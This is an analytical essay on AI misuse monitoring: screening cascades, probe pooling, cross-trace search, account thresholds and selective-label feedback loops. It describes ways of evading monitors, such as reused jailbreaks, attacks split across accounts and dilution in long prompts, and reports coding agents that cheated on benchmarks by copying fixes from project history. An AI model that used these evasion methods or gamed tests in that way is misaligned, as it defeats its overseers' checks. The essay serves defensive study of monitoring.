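| Screen's recall on different actors' conversations | Actor with 1 conversation caught | Actor with 10 | Actor with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every actor, with independent misses | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
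| Spread evenly between 0% and 100% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% for half the actors, 10% for the other half | 50% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 100% for half the actors, 0% for the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### How much one actor's misses overlap

For one person pursuing one aim in one style, the bottom of the table is probably closer to the truth than the top. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time and similar texts similar scores, so a person who repeats a disguise doesn't face a new, independent chance of being caught in each conversation. Some disguises also work for many purposes. OpenAI tests its safeguards against "universal jailbreaks", which succeed on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each, and considers it likely that some exist for any model based on deep learning. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown,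 Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month exercise in which testers reused variants of the same attack even after switching accounts.

At its looser cutoff, Alfano and colleagues' probe for cyber misuse caught 93.1% of harmful passages and 94.1% of harmful sessions. If its misses were independent, it would have caught 99.5% of sessions with two harmful passages. The misses therefore probably cluster in particular sessions, unless most harmful sessions contained only one harmful passage.

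Other factors make the misses less correlated. A project moves from one subject to another, and some steps are harder to disguise than others. Most people also need several attempts to find a wording that works, and the screen may catch the failed attempts. A careless misuser is therefore much easier to notice than a careful one, even if the screen's average recall on conversations is the same for both.

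A company could measure the overlap by planting each test actor's full set of conversations in its traffic. For example, it could ask each of 20 testers to pursue one aim over ten conversations in their own way. It can't measure the overlap from its past cases, because those would leave out any actor whose every conversation the screen dropped.

### When no single conversation looks dangerous

So far, each of the actor's conversations has been dangerous by itself. An actor can also divide a project into steps that look harmless individually. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for any monitor that reads one transcript at a time. Let *P₁* be the probability distribution of dangerous transcripts and *P₀* that of harmless ones. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions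 are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The transcripts that a monitor flags form one such set, so

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P₀*, *P₁*)

If the total variation distance (TV) between harmless and dangerous transcripts is 0, recall equals the false positive rate at every cutoff. A screen that escalates 1% of harmless conversations catches 1% of the dangerous ones, and one that escalates 40% catches 40%. A more capable model does no better, because the transcripts contain no information that distinguishes the two groups.

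Xu tested this with an assistant that holds personal data for several customers and sometimes gives one customer another's data. A plausible delivery address reads the same whoever it belongs to, and nine language models did no better than chance at spotting such leaks. When the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as an address, a 20-line program spotted every leak, but the language models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless items correctly passed; chance is 50%). Telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A monitor can therefore fail because the signal is absent or because it doesn't use the signal, and better instructions help only with the second problem. Xu tested models up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may use the signal better.

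Steps in a real project usually leave some signal. Brown and colleagues had one model divide hacking exercises among agents in separate accounts, giving each agent what looked like an ordinary engineering task. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that read one context at a time caught about 20% of these divided attacks. It caught nearly all attacks carried out step by step within one conversation.

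### Searching many traces at once

Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, treat the problem as a search for a "witness", a set of traces (records of conversations or agent runs) that together break a rule. In their main example, requests about encrypted files and file recovery look like ordinary administration until someone reads them together and recognises preparations for ransomware. Their system, Meerkat, works in four steps:

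1. An embedding model turns each trace into a vector, and a clustering program groups similar traces, then groups the groups.
2. A language model agent receives the traces, the clusters and the rule in plain English.
3. The agent scans the collection, sets aside groups that look harmless and reads suspicious ones closely.
4. It gives each trace a score for how likely it is to belong to a witness, and gives a verdict on the whole collection.

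Each misuse test mixed six related traces with 120 or 600 harmless ones. Stein and colleagues compared Meerkat with a monitor that scores each trace alone, two monitors that also take account of other traces (one Bayesian, one buffer-based), and an agent that searches without clusters. The table gives average precision, which is 1 if the six traces rank above all the harmless ones. Random ranking would score about 0.05 in the smaller collections and 0.01 in the larger ones.

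| Subject, harmless traffic | Model | Meerkat | Agent without clusters | Each trace alone | Bayesian | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 20× | Qwen3.5 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.125 | 0.243 | 0.191 |
| Cyber, 20× | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.445 | 0.842 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.229 |
| Cyber, 100× | Qwen3.5 | 0.098 | 0.456 | 0.011 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Cyber, 100× | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.297 | 0.136 | – | 0.053 | 0.021 |
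| Biology, 20× | Qwen3.5 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.054 | 0.176 | 0.142 |
| Biology, 20× | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.100 | 0.050 | – | 0.246 | 0.095 |
| Biology, 100× | Qwen3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.026 |
| Biology, 100× | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.015 | 0.010 | – | 0.020 | 0.011 |

In the larger collections, scoring each trace alone was no better than random, as Xu's limit would predict for traces with no individual signal. All four other methods beat that monitor wherever a figure for it is available. Another method scored higher than Meerkat in four of these eight settings, and in two of those four it was the agent without clusters, although Stein and colleagues write that Meerkat outperforms the alternatives in all settings. Reading traces together clearly helps, but the benefit of clustering them first depends on the model and the data.

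The search is also unreliable. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 on one of the hardest cyber cases, ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. It ranked the traces better than chance in one of the ten runs at the lowest level and five of the ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. Meerkat has still found things that people had overlooked. In 464 successful runs on CyBench, a public test of hacking skills, it found 16 in which the agent had cheated, about four times as many as earlier audits had found, though the total number is unknown.

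A day's traffic in the worked example would fill about 16,700 collections of 600 conversations. If the company divided its logs at random, an actor's six conversations would almost never end up in the same collection. The company therefore has to group conversations by account or by similarity first. This grouping acts as another screen, because an agent can't find a witness whose parts are in different groups.

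Brown and colleagues' own monitor groups requests in live traffic. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and the system places the request in a cluster with similar ones from any account. A language model reads the most suspicious requests in a cluster if a new request scores high or if the sum of the cluster's highest scores is large enough. A request with a moderate score can therefore still be read later, because its score counts towards the cluster's total. But a cluster needs several requests above a minimum score to qualify, so a project whose steps all look innocent enough to score below that minimum never reaches the language model.

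With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, this monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a similar refusal rate. With 100 times as many harmless conversations, this monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, both while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic. In the worked example, a 1.47% rate would mean refusals in 147,000 harmless conversations a day, and dangerous conversations are about a thousand times rarer there than in the 100-to-1 test. Unexpectedly, the monitor was more likely to react when testers reused a jailbreak across accounts, because the variants accumulated in the same clusters. The same repetition helps a misuser get past an ordinary screen.

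### Dilution in long transcripts

A single long conversation can hide harm in a similar way. A probe scores each token, then combines the scores into one, a step called pooling. Kramár and colleagues tested several kinds of pooling on Gemini by placing short requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts, built in a similar way, averaged over 900,000 tokens. They trained all but one of the probes in the table only on shorter prompts.

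| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average of any ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
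| Highest single tokens (20 heads) | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

A plain average over tokens dilutes a short dangerous passage, and more so in longer prompts. An attention probe learns to give important tokens more weight, but the other tokens can still outweigh them if there are enough of them. If each important token gets a thousand times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 of them carry 98% of the total weight in a 2,000-token prompt but only 9% in a million-token prompt.

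The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected moves a window of ten tokens along the text, calculates a weighted average inside each position of the window, and keeps the highest:

score = max over *t* of (weighted average of tokens *t* − 9 to *t*)

Ordinary text outside the window can't lower its average score, so a long prompt no longer hides the attack. But a longer prompt contains more windows that could raise a false alarm. If windows are independent and each harmless one has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cutoff, a harmless prompt with 1,000 windows has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one with a million windows has a 63% chance. Averaging over ten tokens smooths out isolated high scores, which probably explains why the window probe raised far fewer false alarms than the probes that used the highest-scoring individual tokens.

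Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much training compute. Neither remedy helps much against attacks that build up over several messages, presumably because no short stretch of such a conversation has to look alarming.

### Risk thresholds for accounts

Combining an account's conversation scores involves the same choice as combining token scores. An average, such as the share of conversations that the screen flags, dilutes ten dangerous conversations among a thousand harmless ones. Acting on any single flag catches more misusers, but also many people who merely use the product a lot.

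OpenAI sets risk thresholds for accounts, and these vary by product. When an account reaches a threshold in biology or cybersecurity monitoring, the company may send it for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. The company looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits. It may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, limit its access to advanced capabilities or ban it.

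The next table shows the effect of a threshold based only on the number of flags, for a hypothetical screen with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate. For misusers, it counts only flags on dangerous conversations.

| Flags needed | Ten dangerous conversations, independent misses | Ten dangerous conversations, all caught or all missed | Two dangerous conversations, independent misses | Harmless user with 100 conversations |
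|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| 5 | 62% | 50% | 0% | 0.3% |

A threshold of three flags excludes most harmless users but misses every misuser who needs only two conversations. It also can't catch anyone whose conversations the screen always misses. The last column understates the risk of reaching the threshold for some harmless users. False alarms tend to fall on the same people, so a toxicologist or a security researcher could reach it every month. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason and offers vetted professionals separate access.

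Account thresholds take little computing because the screen has already produced the scores, but they require the company to know which person sent each request. When another business builds a product on OpenAI's models, thousands of people may share its account. The business can attach a safety identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole product. Without identifiers, one person's flags are mixed with everyone else's. Similarly, some API requests carry no persistent conversation identifier, so OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour can't join them into one sequence.

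### Summaries of summaries

A count of flags also discards what the conversations were about. When Anthropic let Claude operate computers in October 2024, it wanted to detect uses that are harmful only in bulk. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method Anthropic adopted:

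1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and any real-world outcome.
2. A language model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions and assigns a level of harm.
3. Staff read the reports with worrying ratings. If they agree with a report, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's others.

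The model has instructions to report obvious harms even if they aren't on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. This is an advantage over a classifier trained on known categories.

Summarisation is expensive because a language model has to read every conversation. Sumers and colleagues give no cost figures, but if each summary cost as much as a review in the worked example ($0.05), summarising all 10 million conversations would cost $500,000 a day, a hundred times what the cascade costs. A company could save money by summarising only accounts that a cheaper screen has flagged, but the method's recall could then be no higher than the screen's.

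Each level of summary can also drop something. Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. These are good results for ordinary interactions, but they are weak evidence about the rare dangerous ones, where the important detail may be a single question in a long session. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that extracting the relevant facts first helped language models judge transcripts of over 50,000 tokens, but that an extract that was too neutral could omit the signs of harm. The second summary and the harm rating can also miss misuse. If each of the three steps kept 95% of the misusers that reached it, only 86% would reach a human reviewer.

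The user-level reports are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings against staff judgements, but did not publish the figures. Staff opened the underlying interactions only after concluding from a report that something was wrong. If a summary omitted the harm, they would have judged the user harmless and counted no miss, which is another case of verification bias. To measure these losses, Anthropic would have to plant misusers whose activity it already knows, or read the original interactions of some users whose reports looked harmless. Sumers and colleagues point out that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at scale, so planting misusers is probably easier.

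## Adaptive misusers and unfamiliar kinds of misuse

Most of the evidence on cascades comes from search, legal review and medicine, where the items being screened don't change in response. But a person who misuses an AI model may notice that a request failed and try a different one. The screen's recall on a fixed test set is then a poor guide to how often that person will eventually succeed.

### Recall against repeated attempts

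Suppose a screen has 95% recall and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past it. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 95% recall, the chance that the screen misses at least one attempt is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. Yet almost everyone who makes ten attempts also triggers the screen at least once, so 95% recall is excellent if the company uses the screen to find misusers afterwards. If it uses the screen to block responses, two in five people who make ten attempts get something through.

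The calculation is too favourable to the company if misusers can reuse an approach that has succeeded. Suppose they have 100 possible approaches, of which the screen always catches 95 and always misses five. Someone who tries them in random order needs about 17 attempts on average to find one of the five. If they use only that approach from then on, the screen's recall against them is zero, although its recall on a test set with equal numbers of each approach is still 95%.

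Two OpenAI tests show how much a result can depend on who wrote the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests in a test that OpenAI drew from synthetic data, red-teaming and real traffic. It refused only 10.3% of a second set of severe biology prompts, which attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models, according to OpenAI's later report on Astra. Both figures measure the model's own refusals, not a screen's recall, and the two tests used different requests. Astra refused 98.2% of the second set. An attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training wrote half of those prompts, so the improvement is probably not just memorisation.

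A fixed test set still contains only attacks that someone has already written. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against attackers that adjust their strategy to its answers. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. A company could report its screen's recall in the same way.

### Whether the cheapest stage becomes the weakest point

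A cascade misses a request if the screen drops it or the reviewer clears it, so a misuser needs to defeat only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probes cut the computation a cascade needs by more than a factor of ten, warn that even a small loss of quality in the screen could give an attacker a significant advantage if attacks on the screen are easier to find. They add that probes may be less robust to direct attack than separate classifiers, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

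Suppose a dangerous request has a 1% chance of getting past the reviewer and an independent 5% chance of getting past the screen. Reviewing every request gives 99% recall and the cascade gives 94%. Many companies would accept that loss for a tenfold saving, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts goes undetected rises from 10% to 46%.

It is less certain whether screens that use little compute are easier to evade. In Anthropic's later red-teaming, the cascade that used a probe as its screen had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities. That rate is based on a single vulnerability, but it suggests that a probe is not necessarily the weak point.

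A real misuser also gets less information than a tester. If the company blocks a response, the user learns that the attempt failed. If the company only searches its logs afterwards, the user learns nothing until the company acts against the account, but already has the response. Outside testers found reusable ways past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, while four private firms that tested Astra found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The GPT-5.6 testers could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and see the classifiers' labels in real time. In earlier tests with the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI also switched off some of its mitigations and enforcement. An ordinary user would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses.

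The misuser also has to get the model to answer. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. If the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and the screen independently catches 95%, only 0.5% of attempts get an answer without being escalated, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 40% to 5%. If the model answers every request that the screen misses, the chance stays at 40%. A dangerous request that looks like routine research may well get past both. To find out how much protection refusals add, the company has to measure how often both fail on the same request.

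Failed attempts also put the account at risk. The next table assumes that the company closes an account after a set number of flags, and that the screen has 95% recall with independent misses.

| Flags before closure | Chance of at least one success, one account | Chance of at least one success, five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 14% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% |

Account closure works much better against someone who needs several successes. With one account and a limit of three flags, the chance of getting five requests through is about six in a million. But if the first success can be repeated at will, the chance is 14%, as in the table. OpenAI can also make later attempts harder by applying a stricter refusal boundary, which it trained into Astra, to accounts it considers higher-risk.

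Extra accounts undo much of this protection. OpenAI acknowledges that misusers probe safeguards repeatedly and coordinate across accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved stolen customer credentials, so the misuser risked someone else's account.

### Misuse absent from the training data

A screen learns to give high scores to the kinds of misuse in its training examples, so a new kind may score no higher than ordinary traffic. Suppose 20 of the 100 dangerous conversations in the worked example are a new kind, and the screen escalates only 1% of them but 90% of the familiar 80. Its recall falls to about 72%. As with planted conversations, a test set with only familiar kinds would still show 90% recall.

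OpenAI's cascade has this limit by design, because its first stage screens only for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It would drop a plan to rig an election that involved none of these topics, even if the reviewer could have recognised the danger. OpenAI has other safeguards for other harms, but a company can't train a topic classifier for a danger it hasn't thought of.

A more capable reviewer may also miss unfamiliar misbehaviour. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a coding agent that was supposed to fix a software fault but looked up the finished fix in the project's version history. Claude Opus 4.6 classified this action as "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the loophole. This is a single example, but it suggests that sending every log to the reviewer wouldn't be enough to find new kinds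 of misuse.

### When only escalated conversations get labels

A company can retrain its screen on the reviewer's verdicts, but the reviewer judges only what the old screen escalated, so the verdicts include no examples of misuse that the old screen missed. This is an instance of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) illustrate with bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates the problem to verification bias in medicine.

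Suppose 200 conversations a day are of a new type and 20 of them are dangerous, a true risk of 10%. The screen escalates half of the 200, and the reviewer correctly labels ten as dangerous. If the company then treats everything the screen dropped as harmless, its training data will have ten of the 200 labeled dangerous, an apparent risk of 5%. The table assumes that after each retraining, the screen escalates a share of this group equal to five times the risk in the latest data.

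| | Share of the group escalated | Dangerous ones found a day | Risk in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50% | 10 | 5% |
| After one retraining | 25% | 5 | 2.5% |
| After two | 12.5% | 2.5 | 1.25% |
| After three | 6.3% | 1.25 | 0.6% |

There are still 20 dangerous conversations a day, but to the company this kind of misuse appears to be dying out.

Leaving the dropped conversations out of the training data would prevent this decline. The data would then show ten dangerous conversations among 100 labelled ones, which is the correct 10%. But this works only because the example assumes that the escalated half is typical of the group. Once the screen escalates none of the group, no new label can correct its score. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same trap in an AI system where a fast component decides which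 actions to carry out and learns only from those:

share of training data ∝ share of all candidates × chance of being carried out

If a kind of item has no chance of being labelled, it never enters the training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeatedly retraining on accepted cases alone can end arbitrarily far from the solution that complete labels would give, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

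Standard statistical corrections often fail here too, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains. They typically give extra weight to labelled items that resemble the unlabelled ones, so they need at least a few labelled items of each kind. The paper proposes using the consistency of expert decisions to make up for some of the missing labels. This suits a court or a hospital better than a cascade, where a classifier dropped the items and no expert judged them.

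Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a new screen is better than the old one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve. If a company knows only about the dangerous conversations that its old screen escalated, that screen's measured recall is always 100%. Suppose that, of 100 dangerous conversations, the old screen caught 90, and a new screen catches 86 of those and nine of the ten that the old one missed. The company's records would show 96% recall for the new screen and 100% for the old one, although the true figures are 95% and 90%.

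### Searching without named categories

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, helps people find misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. It compares groups of AI agents, such as different models doing the same tasks, and directs a person to whatever one group does unusually often:

1. A language model reduces each action to two short lines about what the agent did and why, leaving out names specific to the project.
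2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, and a program places the vectors on a flat map so that similar actions lie close together.
3. At each point *p* on the map, the tool calculates how much denser group *g* is than the other groups: difference = density of *g* at *p* − average density of the other groups at *p*.
4. A person reads actions from the places with the largest differences, in an order that avoids near-duplicates.

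Zhong and colleagues tested it on three sets of coding tasks and measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

| Coding tasks | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 | 6-fold |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 | 10-fold |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 | 23-fold |

The Commit0 finding was new. Agents were supposed to rewrite code that the test's designers had removed, but some copied the original from the project's history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

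Misuse would be much harder to find in deployment logs. On ImpossibleBench, misbehaviour made up 1.1% of the actions in the group under study, about a thousand times the prevalence in the worked example. If the 23-fold saving held at one in 100,000, a person would still have to read about 4,300 conversations to find the first case, which would take about 360 hours at five minutes each. The saving probably wouldn't hold, because very rare misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster, as Zhong and colleagues warn. The tool also reduces only the human reading, since a language model still has to summarise every action.

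Removing the comparison group raised the number of actions read on ImpossibleBench from four to 62 but hardly changed the other two results. An AI company could compare this month's traffic with last month's, but misuse equally common in both months would not stand out. The test measured the time to a first find, not recall, so it can't show how many other kinds of misbehaviour the tool would overlook.

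Once a search has found a new kind of misuse, the company can add it to the reviewer's instructions, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope to the prompts of several language models that were checking for cheating on ImpossibleBench. At a 5% false positive rate, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44%, but recall for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made the stronger model focus too narrowly on those tricks. A company should therefore retest its reviewer on the old kinds of misuse whenever it adds a new one.

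### Random review, different evidence and old logs

Reviewing a random share of all conversations, including those below the cutoff, breaks the feedback loop because every conversation then has some chance of getting a label. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* notes that choosing at random only among items that already passed the gate leaves the rest with no chance.

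After three retrainings in the selective-labels example, the screen drops about 19 of the new type's 20 dangerous conversations each day. If the reviewer reads a random 1% of everything dropped, it will see one of them about every five days. The company can give each one found a weight of 100 in training, which on average restores the correct risk. The extra 99,000 reviews a day would double the review bill to about $10,000. One find every five days is far too few to measure recall precisely, but a single find may be enough to reveal a new kind of misuse.

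Random review also works against people who have learned to get past the screen, because nothing they write changes the chance that their conversations are selected. If someone's conversations always get past the screen, a reviewer that reads a random 1% of dropped conversations has a 10% chance of reading at least one of ten, and a 63% chance of reading at least one of 100. The reviewer still has to recognise the misuse, and the Opus example shows that it may not. People can't do all the reviewing instead, because only about one dropped conversation in a million is dangerous.

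Screens that use different evidence make adapting harder. If a misuser has an independent 5% chance of getting past each screen, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 40% with one screen and about 2.5% with two. Misses are less likely to be independent when both screens are classifiers reading the same text. Rewording a request doesn't change evidence from outside the conversation, such as the signs of stolen or leaked credentials that Anthropic's new system for business customers also looks for. Such evidence could also reveal an unfamiliar kind of misuse, but only if the misuse comes with unusual account activity.

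When the company learns of a new pattern, it can search its old logs for it. In the worked example, thirty days of traffic is 300 million conversations. A screen with a 1% false positive rate would escalate 3 million of them, which would cost $150,000 to review. A screen built only for the new pattern might wrongly escalate one in 10,000, which would cost $1,500 to review. If the company didn't save the model's activations, it has to run the model over the old text again to use a probe, which removes much of the probe's cost advantage.

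Deletion limits how far back such a search can go. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company deletes business customers' conversations with its most capable models after 30 days, unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The deleted conversations are therefore the ones that the screen dropped. If a new kind of misuse produces 20 dangerous conversations a day and the company recognises it after 90 days, it will already have deleted about 1,200 of the 1,800, apart from any it had flagged.

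Anthropic planned to introduce a system from autumn 2026 for customers who don't let it keep their conversations. The system can store the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated checks cover a rolling window of traffic, so they can connect recent events, but the customer's staff review the flags. OpenAI is testing an equivalent that gives it only the type and severity of a suspected problem unless the customer chooses to share more. Under both systems, the AI company may never receive the confirmed examples it needs to retrain its screen.
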